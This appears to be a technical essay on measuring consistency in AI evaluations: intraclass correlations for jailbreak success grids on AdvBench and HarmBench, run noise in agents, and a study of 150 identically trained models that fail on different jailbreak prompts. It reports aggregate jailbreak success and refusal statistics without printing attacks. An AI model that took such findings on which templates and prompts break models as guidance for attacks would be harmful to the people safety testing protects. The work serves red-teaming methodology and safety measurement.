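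The duplicates might be useful because the design lacks repeated attempts at the same prompt, and two prompts that differ by a word or two are almost that. Interaction and noise together make up 75% of AdvBench's variance. If a model regularly fails on one prompt in such a pair but not the other, much of that 75% is noise, or at least sensitivity to trivial changes of wording. If each model responds alike to near-duplicates while different models respond differently, the model-specific weaknesses are real. The 24 variations of the bomb question, each given to four models, would alone provide 96 cells for this comparison.

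## Repeated runs of one agent on GAIA and FRAMES

ICC(1) can also be computed when every column of the table is a run of the same system. The rows are still prompts or questions, but the variance within a row now comes only from noise between runs, not from differences between models. ICC(1) is then the correlation between two runs of the system on the same question.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used the coefficient this way on AI agents, which search the web and use other tools over several steps. Its two benchmarks test ability rather than safety, so a 1 means a correct answer. GAIA's validation set has 165 questions at three levels, from those that need at most one tool to those that need long sequences of actions. FRAMES has 824 questions that require facts from several documents, and the researchers drew 50 of them at random. Nearly every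 system answered each question 64 times, but one expensive agent, o4-mini deep research, had only eight runs. A language model compared the answers with the correct ones, and a run that crashed or exceeded two minutes counted as wrong. The run noise therefore includes the effects of slow websites and any inconsistency in the grading, as well as the agent's own randomness.

On GAIA, the ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. For FRAMES, the paper's abstract gives a range of 0.4955 to 0.7118, but its results include a higher value of 0.735 for GPT-4o with web search. The lowest GAIA value came from GPT-4o on Level 3, the 26 hardest questions, which it answered correctly 6.6% of the time. GPT-5 answered the same questions correctly 44.2% of the time, with an ICC of 0.629. Both models could search the web, and the researchers ran the tests in October 2025.

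The one-way model fits this design better than it fits a success grid, because the third run on one question has nothing in common with the third run on another, so there is no column effect for the model to omit. Repetition is also cleaner with an agent than with people, who cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

### Higher ICC, less consistent runs

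Mustahsan and colleagues treat the ICC as a measure of how consistently an agent behaves. They conclude from the results on Levels 1 and 2 that GPT-5 is "not just more capable but also more reliable" than GPT-4o, and draw a similar conclusion from Level 3. But the ICC also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. The paper reports the between-question variance and the ICC, which together determine the within-question variance. Twice the within-question variance is the probability that two runs on the same question give different results.

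| GAIA level and agent | Accuracy | ICC(1) | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

GPT-5 has a higher ICC than GPT-4o on all three GAIA levels, but its runs agree more often than GPT-4o's only on Level 1. On Level 3, they disagree about twice as often. GPT-4o still has the lower ICC there because it fails nearly all Level 3 questions in nearly every run. Its between-question variance is therefore tiny (0.019, against 0.160 for GPT-5), and even a little variation between runs is large by comparison.

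*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency without using the spread between tasks. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs on a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 when all runs give the same result and 0 when half succeed. The agent's score is the average over tasks. This compares the variance between runs on each task with 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no result can have. On Level 3, GPT-4o would score about 0.83 and GPT-5 about 0.63, which reverses the order of their ICCs. This measure also depends on accuracy, since an agent that is right 6.6% of the time can't score below 0.75, however much its results vary between runs.

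Mustahsan and colleagues also propose that developers who swap one agent for another should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. Their FRAMES results are a counterexample. With web search, GPT-4o was right 63.5% of the time with an ICC of 0.735, and GPT-5 was right 77.3% of the time with an ICC of 0.496. GPT-5's runs disagreed more often, on 18% of questions against 13%. But with 64 runs on each of 50 questions, run noise gives the difference in accuracy a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points, so the gain of 14 points on these questions isn't luck. The gain might be smaller or larger on the other 774 questions, and the ICC can't tell us which. They also recommend reporting accuracy, ICC and within-question variance together, which is much better because readers can use the within-question variance to spot cases like Level 3.

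### The ceiling with one run per cell

The within-prompt variance of a success grid includes run noise, so treating all of it as model-specific overstates the differences between models. In the earlier example of identical models, where half the prompts succeed 90% of the time and half 10%, ICC(1) was 0.64, so 36% of the variance would look model-specific even though it is all run noise. Averaging ten runs in each cell would cut the noise variance from 0.09 to 0.009 and raise ICC(1) to 0.95.

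More generally, let pᵢ be the probability that prompt i succeeds on a single run and p the base rate. The total variance of the zeros and ones is p(1−p), and the part that lies between prompts is var(pᵢ). With identical models, therefore,

ICC(1) = var(pᵢ) / (p(1−p))

This value is a ceiling, because models that also have weak spots of their own will agree less than copies of one model would. If the two groups of prompts succeeded 70% and 30% of the time, instead of 90% and 10%, the ceiling would be only 0.16. When the models differ, each model's ceiling is its run-to-run ICC, and the ICC for the whole grid can't be much above the average of these ceilings, apart from sampling error.

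The 0.25 for the four chat models on AdvBench means little until one knows this ceiling. If two runs of the same model correlated at only 0.30, the four models would share nearly all of the stable differences between prompts. If two runs correlated at 0.90, most of the stable differences would be specific to a model. (Dividing by the ceiling is the usual correction for noise in a correlation.)

Wang's results suggest a rough value for the ceiling on tests of ability. Wang splits the variance of a model's scores into variance from questions and variance from runs, and finds that the success probabilities of individual questions closely follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1−p. The variance of that distribution is p(1−p)/2, so the ceiling would be 0.5 at every base rate. HarmBench's 0.53 would then already be at the ceiling. But five of the six GAIA values above exceed 0.5, so the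 rule isn't universal, and Wang had data only from benchmarks that score correct answers. The ceiling also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, runs contributed more variance than questions at a temperature of 0.8 and less at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

The closest evidence for harmful prompts comes from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025). Larsen gave 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, without any attack, to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. At the highest temperature, 1.0, the label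 changed across the five seeds for 13% to 24% of requests. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, it still changed for 5% to 12%. Some of this variation came from the judge, which gave mixed labels on nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same response all five times.

These rates probably understate the run-to-run noise in the four-model grid. Larsen's models refused 79% to 93% of the time, which leaves little room for results to vary, and each model was less stable on the requests it complied with more often. An attack that succeeds on half or three quarters of prompts probably makes the results on many of them similarly unstable. Rerunning the attack itself could also produce a different result.

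Copyright requests, which Larsen identified by keywords, were the least stable category. On 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. They also had the highest rate of full compliance, 46%, which is some evidence against the conjecture that copyright prompts make up much of HarmBench's floor, the large group of prompts that broke none of the four chat models. However, Larsen's judge looked for compliance, while the judges in the four-model study looked for harm, and an imitation of a song lyric could count as compliance without counting as harmful.

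### Noise left in the question means

Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the between-question variance as the variance of the question means. This estimate is too large by the within-question variance divided by T, because a mean over T runs still contains some noise. The excess matters little for their main results but would matter a great deal for a success grid. The standard estimate, which Liljequist and colleagues derive from the expected mean squares, subtracts it. Mustahsan and colleagues mention that the noise shrinks in proportion to T, but they don't subtract it in the main text, and they calculate the within-question variance in their appendix without adding a correction.

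With 64 runs, the difference is slight. GPT-4o's 0.304 on Level 3 would become 0.296 under the standard formula. The difference is considerable with four columns. For the grids from *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, which used the standard formula, the uncorrected one would raise the coefficient from 0.25 to 0.37 for AdvBench and from 0.53 to 0.58 for HarmBench, shrinking the gap between the benchmarks by a quarter. Even if all results were independent, the uncorrected formula would give a coefficient of about 1/(k+1) for k models, which is 0.20 for four models and 0.33 for two.

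Mustahsan and colleagues recalculated the ICC for smaller numbers of runs and found that it falls as runs accumulate, which the missing subtraction also explains. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean and advise using 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. But one can remove the small bias from the value at 64 runs and calculate what the uncorrected formula should give with fewer runs.

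| Runs per question | GPT-5, Level 3: reported | Predicted from bias | GPT-4o, Level 3: reported | Predicted from bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.428 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 0.658 | 0.659 | 0.382 | 0.402 |
| 8 | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.341 | 0.353 |
| 16 | 0.631 | 0.635 | 0.322 | 0.326 |
| 32 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.313 | 0.311 |
| 64 | 0.629 | – | 0.304 | – |

The predictions are almost exact for GPT-5, and on Levels 1 and 2 they are within about 0.01 of the reported values for both agents. They are least accurate for GPT-4o on Level 3 with two runs, perhaps because it ever answers so few of the 26 questions correctly. The formula therefore produces almost all of the decline, and the close match suggests that the researchers' code uses the formula as printed.

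This undermines the advice about how many runs to use. With the subtraction, an estimate from a few runs would be less precise but not systematically too high. Beyond a few runs, the number of questions limits precision much more than the number of runs. For GPT-5 on the 26 Level 3 questions, the usual formula for normally distributed scores gives a standard error of about 0.08 with eight runs and 0.07 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend aiming for 0.03, which no number of runs on those questions would reach.

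### "Poor", "moderate" and "good"

Mustahsan and colleagues also grade the coefficient, calling reliability poor below 0.50, moderate from 0.50 to 0.75, and good from 0.75. The scale comes from Koo and Li's *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (2016), a paper for clinical researchers. One of its examples is testing whether an ultrasound method for measuring curvature of the spine gives the same reading each time for the same patient.

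Koo and Li call their cut-offs a suggestion and say there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of scans taken after heel surgery, instead uses a scale by Cicchetti on which values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and higher values excellent. GPT-5's 0.629 on Level 3 is moderate on Koo and Li's scale and good on Cicchetti's. HarmBench's 0.53 is moderate on Koo and Li's scale and fair on Cicchetti's.

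Koo and Li also advise having at least 30 varied subjects, and Level 3 has only 26 questions. They apply the labels to the confidence interval, not to the estimate alone. GPT-5's 95% interval runs from roughly 0.51 to 0.76, so by their rule GPT-5's reliability is "moderate to good", which spans two of their four labels.

The main problem, which better cut-offs wouldn't solve, is that clinicians and safety testers have different aims. Patients differ, and an instrument is useful if it can tell them apart despite its errors. Koo and Li warn that a low ICC may only mean that the subjects were too similar. In a safety test, similar results on all prompts may be what developers want. Suppose a model gives harmful content 1% of the time on every prompt. Two runs agree on 98% of prompts, but the ICC is 0, which counts as "poor". A model that never gives harmful content has no variance, so its ICC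 is undefined. A model that always fails on half the prompts and never on the rest has an ICC of 1, which counts as "excellent".

The labels are even less suitable when the columns are different models. AdvBench's ICC of 0.25 would be poor on both scales, but it could be low because the models have different weaknesses, the prompts are very similar, or single runs are noisy, and only the noise would be a fault in the measurement.

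### Wording and run noise in Brittlebench

A third way to fill the columns is to give one model the same question in different wordings. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Brittlebench* with eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They added typos, stray spaces or quotation marks, put extra material such as a persona around the question, or paraphrased it. To check that the questions were still answerable, they had a language model judge 2,400 examples of the riskiest kinds of change, and it found five that had lost crucial information.

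Brittleness here means the share of a model's variance that comes from different wordings of the same question, which is essentially one minus the intraclass correlation. It was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On two of the benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, it was over half.

In their appendix, Romanou and colleagues divide the variance into three parts by applying the law of total variance twice. The first is item difficulty, the variance across questions in average success over all wordings and runs. The second is the effect of wording, or how much a question's probability of success changes from one wording to another. The third is run noise, the variance between runs with the same question and wording.

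With one run per wording, the effect of wording can't be separated from random variation between runs. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, however it is worded, ten wordings with one run each will produce about five right answers and five wrong ones, which looks like extreme sensitivity to wording. Random variation between runs can only increase the variance within questions, so Romanou and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

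They assume that run noise is negligible when a model's output is nearly deterministic, and they ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0. Larsen's data give some reason to doubt this assumption. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses in all five runs for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. Differently worded responses can still give the same answer, so run noise probably affects a multiple-choice test less than these figures suggest. Part of the wording effect is certainly real, because typos lowered average accuracy across six benchmarks by 9.3 percentage points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, and run noise can't lower average accuracy systematically.

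A success grid has the same three parts, with models in place of wordings. The within-prompt variance, 75% of the total on AdvBench and 47% on HarmBench, is likewise only an upper bound on model-specific failure, because it also includes run noise. A second run in every cell would tighten this bound, since half the rate at which the two runs disagree estimates the run noise. AdvBench's grid has 2,080 cells, so the disagreement rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

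When the total number of runs is fixed, adding questions makes an average score more precise than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, if scores vary five times as much between questions as between runs of the same question, 400 runs spread over 100 questions give an average with a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on 10 questions. Researchers estimating an attack success rate should therefore get a more precise result from new prompts than from repeats. But if they run each prompt only once, they cannot tell how much of the disagreement between models is noise, however many prompts they add.

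## 150 small models with known training histories

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* whether a model would fail on the same prompts if its developers retrained it from scratch on the same data. They collected 20 responses per prompt from each of 150 models, enough to separate model-specific failure from run noise. They knew exactly how the models were related because the models came from a planned series of training runs.

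Chat models are trained in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, and post-training teaches the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues took their base models from DataDecide, a public collection that covers 25 data recipes, which are different ways of selecting and filtering the pretraining text. Each recipe has three base models with 1 billion parameters each. These three differ only in their seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. The team post-trained each base model twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

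All the models responded to the same 3,212 prompts, each of which wraps a harmful request in wording meant to get past a refusal. Of these, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and 1,212 came from HarmBench's collection of human-written jailbreaks. A classifier called WildGuard labeled every response as a refusal or not. Each cell of the grid holds a non-refusal rate, the share of a model's coherent responses to a prompt that aren't refusals. This is a looser criterion than attack success, since a response can be harmless without being a refusal.

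### Removing the sampling noise

To compare two models, one can correlate their non-refusal rates over the 3,212 prompts. But 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models wouldn't correlate at 1. Chang and colleagues correct for this noise with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904.

The correction starts by measuring how consistent each model's rates are, by correlating the rates from its odd-numbered responses with those from its even-numbered responses across prompts. This correlation, h, equals T/(T+N), where T is the variance of the true rates and N is the variance of the noise in ten responses.

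That describes ten responses, while the comparison between models uses 20. Doubling the responses halves the noise variance, so the reliability of the full set is

ρ = T / (T + N/2) = 2h / (1 + h)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula for two halves. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes how neuroscientists also use it to estimate how well any model could predict noisy brain recordings. For the first twelve models that Chang and colleagues post-trained, ρ averaged 0.945, which corresponds to an h of about 0.90.

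The last step uses the reliabilities of both models, ρ₁ and ρ₂. The noise in one model's responses is unrelated to the noise in the other's, so it doesn't affect their covariance. It does increase the variance of each model's rates, by a factor of 1/ρ. The observed correlation is therefore too low by a factor of √(ρ₁ρ₂), and dividing by this factor gives the noise-free correlation:

r = r(observed) / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

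Among the first twelve models, those that shared a base model had an average observed correlation of 0.930, and 0.930/0.945 = 0.984.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, point out that the correction assumes independent errors that average to zero for every item. They also show that it can fail badly when reliability is near zero, because it then divides by a tiny, poorly estimated number. When they applied it to two measures of how hard images are for a classifier to learn, it gave correlations above 1 in 70 of 100 image classes. Reliabilities around 0.94 avoid this problem, since the correction then raises a correlation by only about 6%.

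As a direct check, Chang and colleagues also post-trained the first twelve models again with the same seeds, changing only how they divided the work among processors. Each model should behave almost exactly like its repeat, and the corrected correlation between the two averaged 0.9999.

The correction does not remove errors that the judge repeats. If WildGuard consistently mislabels responses to a certain prompt, the error will appear in both halves of the data and be counted as a real property of the model.

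### Same run, same data, different data

Chang and colleagues call two models from the same base model "MZ twins", after monozygotic (identical) twins. The next table compares twins with less closely related pairs. The last column covers the prompts that one model in a pair fails to refuse at least 90% of the time, and gives the share of them that the other model also fails to refuse that often.

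| What the two models share | Mean noise-free correlation | Range over pairs | Reliable failures that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (twins) | 0.984 | 0.966 to 0.994 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.716 to 0.857 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.456 to 0.863 | 58.7% |

The correlation between two models is 0.173 lower when they come from different pretraining runs on the same data than when they share a run, and another 0.032 lower when their data also differs. It fell at both steps for all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the seed.

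The prompt-by-model interaction is therefore real and stable enough to identify a model. Chang and colleagues used the non-refusal rates of one twin from each of the 75 pretraining runs to match every remaining model to its own run. With a random 50 prompts, the matching still worked 98% of the time. Matching models to their data recipe worked for only 24 of 50 models.

But models with different data still share most of their pattern of failure. Only 0.4% of cases had one model in such a pair fail to refuse a prompt at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% of the time. A model-specific weakness in this collection usually means that a prompt works more often on one model than on another, not that it works on only one of them.

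Agreement between models is not always this strong and depends heavily on the behavior measured. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures which questions a model answers differently after someone adds irrelevant text to the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, these effects had almost no correlation between models. Noise would have reduced a true correlation by at most a quarter, so it cannot explain this result. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) studies a training effect on ability and finds more agreement, with independent reinforcement-learning runs largely teaching a model to solve the same problems.

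### How often a model fails

The correlation between two models doesn't depend on their average failure rates, and could be perfect even if one failed twice as often as the other. Chang and colleagues therefore analyzed the models' average non-refusal rates separately, and divided the variance of these averages among the stages of training. The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance, the base model within a recipe for 32% and the order of the post-training examples for 19%.

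One can divide the pattern of failure in the same way. If models have similar spreads of rates, the noise-free correlation between two models is the share of their stable variance they have in common. All 150 models have about 77.9% of this variance in common. Sharing a data recipe adds 3.2 percentage points, sharing a pretraining run adds 17.3, and the remaining 1.6 depend on the order of the post-training examples. The next table rescales the last three numbers to total 100% (apart from rounding) and sets them beside the shares for the averages. It also gives results with a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the judge.

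| Source of differences between models | Which prompts: WildGuard | Which prompts: Qwen3Guard | How often: WildGuard | How often: Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 14% | 49% | 23% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 78% | 32% | 49% |
| Post-training order | 7% | 7% | 19% | 28% |

A model's failure rate and the particular prompts it fails on therefore have different causes. A developer who changes the pretraining data may well change the failure rate, but most of the change in which prompts the model fails on would have happened anyway if the developer had retrained the model on the same data.

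The table's estimates for the averages are much less certain than those for the pattern. With WildGuard, the 95% interval for the data recipe's share of the differences in the averages runs from 12% to 70%, and with Qwen3Guard, the pretraining run has a larger share than the data recipe. With both judges, the pretraining run is by far the main source of differences in the pattern, and its share is considerably smaller for the averages.

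The averages also don't vary much. Their standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points between recipes, 2.7 between runs on the same data and 2.1 between twins. Together these give a variance of about 0.0024, or 1% of the variance of single yes-or-no results. The model main effect was similarly small for the four chat models on AdvBench and HarmBench.

### Recurring requests and templates

Some harmful requests are easier to refuse than others, and some jailbreak templates are more effective. These differences alone will make any two models agree to some extent on which prompts they refuse. HarmBench's 1,212 human-written jailbreaks let us measure this effect because they combine 300 requests with 91 reusable templates, and most of the requests and templates appear in several prompts.

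For each model, Chang and colleagues estimated the average effect of every template and every request, and subtracted both from the non-refusal rates. The remainder shows whether a particular template and request work better or worse together than their separate effects would predict. The subtraction widened the gap in correlation between twins and models that shared only their data from 0.210 to 0.525. Twins still correlated at 0.946 afterwards, while models that shared only their data correlated at 0.421 and models with different data at 0.365.

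Much of the agreement between unrelated models therefore comes from some templates being stronger and some requests being harder to refuse. The subtraction removed variance that the models had in common, so their differences became a larger share of what was left. The wider gap doesn't mean that the models' individual weaknesses grew. If differences between runs account for 21% of the stable variance before the subtraction and 52.5% after it, the remaining stable variance is at most about 40% of the original.

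As with HarmBench's mix of categories, part of the between-prompt variance therefore comes from the benchmark's construction. With a single template, or only templates of similar strength, ICC(1) would probably be lower for the same models.

Across unrelated models, the best template is less consistent than the broad ranking of templates. A model and its twin had the same most successful template in 67% of cases, compared with only 27% for a model and another run on the same data. Each template's success rate comes from 5 to 24 prompts, and with 91 templates the best one's lead may be small, so the top template would sometimes differ even between very similar models.

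### Rerunning the same seed

Twins share a seed as well as a pretraining run, so the seed could be making them alike. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, which gave the same starting weights and data order. The new runs still diverged from each other, because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences build up. In short test runs with one seed, the weights already differed after the first step.

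After post-training, models from different runs of this seed had a mean correlation of 0.844, slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same data and far below the 0.985 for twins. In two further runs, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order with an existing run did not detectably increase the correlation. Twins therefore resemble each other mainly because they share the weights produced by one training run, and sharing the seed accounts for little of the resemblance.

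Model-specific failure in the one-way model is therefore partly due to chance in training. A developer could not reproduce it even by repeating the training with the same instructions, data and seed, but it is a stable property of the finished model.

### Different safety data

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples, so even the least related pairs have much in common. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of the three base models from their main data recipe, replacing the safety examples in the first stage with others from public sources. Among the new models, twins correlated at 0.966 and different runs at 0.788, a gap very similar to the original.

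Chang and colleagues had predicted that a new model and an old one from the same pretraining run would still correlate at more than 0.811 even if their safety data differed. The actual correlation was 0.558, and for pairs from different runs it was 0.470. Changing the safety data therefore affected the pattern of failure more than changing the pretraining run did, and they limit their conclusion about runs to models with the same post-training.

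Nearly all of this drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts. For models from the same run, the correlation across safety data was 0.390 on those prompts and 0.821 on HarmBench's jailbreaks. The original safety data included almost 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak, and the replacement had none. The original models had probably learned similar responses to prompts of this kind, which made them look more alike on a test from the same source.

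Developers of commercial and open-weight chat models generally use different safety data, so 0.470 may be a better guide to those models than 0.779, although it comes from one data recipe and one replacement dataset. Models of 1 billion parameters are also tiny by current standards, and those in the main comparison all share one architecture and one post-training procedure. Testing larger models would be expensive because it requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, and the gap between twins and other runs was slightly larger, at 0.204 and 0.211.

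### Human labels

WildGuard labels many refusals as non-refusals. In an audit of the 150 models, human labels confirmed only 53% of the responses that WildGuard had marked as non-refusals. Correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. The errors could also distort the correlations. Twins write nearly identical responses, so WildGuard might make the same mistake on both and exaggerate their resemblance.

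Two members of the research team labeled 1,200 responses, three from each of four models for each of 100 prompts, without seeing WildGuard's labels or which model had written each response. With the human labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.635 for twins and 0.479 for other runs on the same data, a gap of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). With WildGuard's labels for the same responses, both correlations were higher and the gap was 0.203. The relative drop from twins to other runs was almost the same, 25% with the human labels and 26% with WildGuard's.

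So the gap does not come from the judge alone. But the human evidence is too limited to measure the gap precisely, and WildGuard could still be exaggerating it considerably. The two labelers settled 332 disagreements by discussion, and the final label agreed about twice as often with the labeler who had registered the prediction as with the other. This probably matters little for the conclusion, since each labeler's original labels also gave a positive gap (0.144 and 0.124).

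### Models as interchangeable raters

The underlying correlation between pairs of these 150 models ranges from 0.456 to 0.994, depending on how the models are related. ICC(1) assumes that models are interchangeable raters, which would make the correlation the same for every pair.

To see what this does to ICC(1), suppose a researcher had collected only one response per cell. Take two models with the same average p and the same spread of success probabilities over the prompts. Their results on a prompt are separate draws, so the only thing that can make them covary is the relation between their success probabilities. The covariance is therefore r × var(pᵢ), where r is the noise-free correlation. Dividing by the total variance p(1−p) gives

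ICC(1) = r × var(pᵢ) / (p(1−p)) = r × ceiling

If the ceiling is 0.64, as in the earlier example of identical models, the single-run ICC(1) would be about 0.63 for twins, 0.52 for different runs on the same data, and 0.50 for models trained on different data.

The real ceiling for these models is lower. It is ρ/(20 − 19ρ), where ρ is the reliability of 20 responses, according to the Spearman–Brown formula applied in reverse from 20 responses to one. For the twelve models of the main data recipe in the final comparison, reliabilities of 0.936 to 0.951 imply a ceiling between 0.42 and 0.49. With a ceiling of 0.46, the three values of ICC(1) become 0.45, 0.37 and 0.36.

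With an ICC(1) of 0.36 from single responses, 64% of the variance lies within prompts. Here, 54% of the total would be run noise, and only about 10% would be stable differences between models. Models can therefore agree strongly, apart from run noise, even when the single-run ICC(1) is modest. A researcher who had only single responses might wrongly conclude that the models mostly fail in their own ways.

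The smaller models are an even clearer example. The next table compares different runs on the same data at each size.

| Model size (parameters) | Average non-refusal rate | Ceiling | Noise-free correlation | Implied single-run ICC(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 78% | 0.21 | 0.784 | 0.16 |
| 300 million | 70% | 0.29 | 0.770 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 49% | 0.46 | 0.814 | 0.37 |

The noise-free correlation is nearly the same at all three sizes, but the implied ICC(1) more than doubles from the smallest models to the largest. The smallest models rarely refuse, so their success probabilities vary less between prompts, and chance accounts for more of the variance in single results. Wang's rule for tests of ability, which sets the ceiling at 0.5 regardless of the base rate, is roughly right for the largest models but far off for the smallest.

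These ceilings don't apply to the four chat models, which faced a different attack and different judges. HarmBench's 0.53 is above 0.46, so the ceiling there must have been higher. AdvBench's 0.25, at a base rate of 75%, is close to the ceilings of the two smaller sizes, so its ceiling could realistically have been low enough for noise alone to explain that value.

An intraclass correlation depends on the panel of models as well as on the benchmark and the noise. On the same prompts, with the same judge and one response per cell, a panel of 1-billion-parameter twins would have an ICC(1) of about 0.45, and a panel with different pretraining data would have one of about 0.36. The ICC(1) for a panel with different safety data would probably be lower still. Researchers who report an intraclass correlation should therefore say how the models are related.

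Related models also add less information than unrelated ones. Chang and colleagues estimate how reliably the average of several models represents the pattern of failure for one data recipe. Three models from separate runs reach a reliability of 0.904, and adding a twin of each raises it to 0.919. Six models from separate runs would reach about 0.95. The three pairs of twins are therefore as reliable as 3.6 unrelated models.

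The number of prompts that seem to break every model, or none, depends on the panel too. Within a pair of twins, 13.9% of prompts break neither model more than one time in ten. The share is 6.1% for all six models of a recipe and 0.6% for 75 models, one from each pretraining run. Larger panels have lower shares partly because more models must withstand the same prompt. The count of 116 HarmBench prompts that broke none of the four chat models might also fall if researchers tested more models, particularly ones with different safety training.

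## NIST's mixed models and the problem of yes-or-no data

The ICC(1) values of 0.25 for AdvBench and 0.53 for HarmBench come from grids with base rates of 74.7% and 45.7%. An intraclass correlation of zeros and ones depends on the base rate, so some of the gap between the two values may not reflect a real difference in how much the prompts vary. One remedy is to model each cell's underlying probability on the log-odds scale.

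*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends models of this kind for AI evaluation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report as NIST AI 800-3. The researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks of ability: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages).

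### One benchmark, or all questions like it

Keller and colleagues distinguish two quantities that an average score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. The two estimates are often close, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are a sample.

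A formula in *Beyond the Singular* (2025) shows how much more. Let a benchmark have n prompts with k runs each. Let μ be the average probability of success and σ² the variance of that probability between prompts. The variance of the average score is then

(μ(1−μ) − σ²) / (nk) + σ²/n

The first term comes from random variation between runs of the same prompt, and more runs reduce it. The second comes from the choice of prompts, so only more prompts can reduce it. The second term disappears for benchmark accuracy, which measures performance only on the prompts in the benchmark.

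If a benchmark has 320 prompts with an average success probability of 50%, and half the variance is between prompts, one run per prompt gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points for the success rate on those prompts and 2.8 points for the success rate on the population they were drawn from. Ten runs per prompt reduce the first standard error to 0.6 points but the second only to 2.1.

The intervals in *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, fit this pattern. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

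The same distinction applies to success grids. The finding that 116 HarmBench prompts broke none of the four chat models describes a fixed benchmark. The confidence intervals given earlier for ICC(1) were for a claim about two populations of prompts, namely that models agree more on prompts like HarmBench's than on prompts like AdvBench's.

### Difficulty on the log-odds scale

The models that Keller and colleagues recommend are called generalized linear mixed models. They are "generalized" because a linear formula predicts a transformation of the probability instead of the result itself. They are "mixed" because some terms are fixed numbers and others are random draws from a distribution. For a success grid, the standard logistic form is

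ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = μ + aᵢ + mⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that prompt i succeeds on model j. The center of the scale is μ, aᵢ is how much more easily prompt i succeeds than average, and mⱼ is how much more easily model j breaks. The aᵢ are draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance var(a).

Adding one unit on this scale multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. This raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. The sum on the right can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1, which an ordinary linear model can't guarantee. The formula assumes that every prompt separates robust models from weak ones equally sharply, which item response theory can relax.

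According to NIST's difficulty estimates, the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than the physics or biology questions. NIST also reports that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results, perhaps because people and models find different questions hard or because the labels are wrong even for people. When its assumptions hold, the mixed model gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do. It needs more assumptions than averaging, but analysts can check some of them against the data.

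NIST also uses the mixed model to split the variance into between-question and within-question parts. It illustrates this with two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" consists of arguments to be judged logically valid or invalid. In the penguin task, the models' results on a single question were more consistent than in "Formal Fallacies", and the questions differed more from each other.

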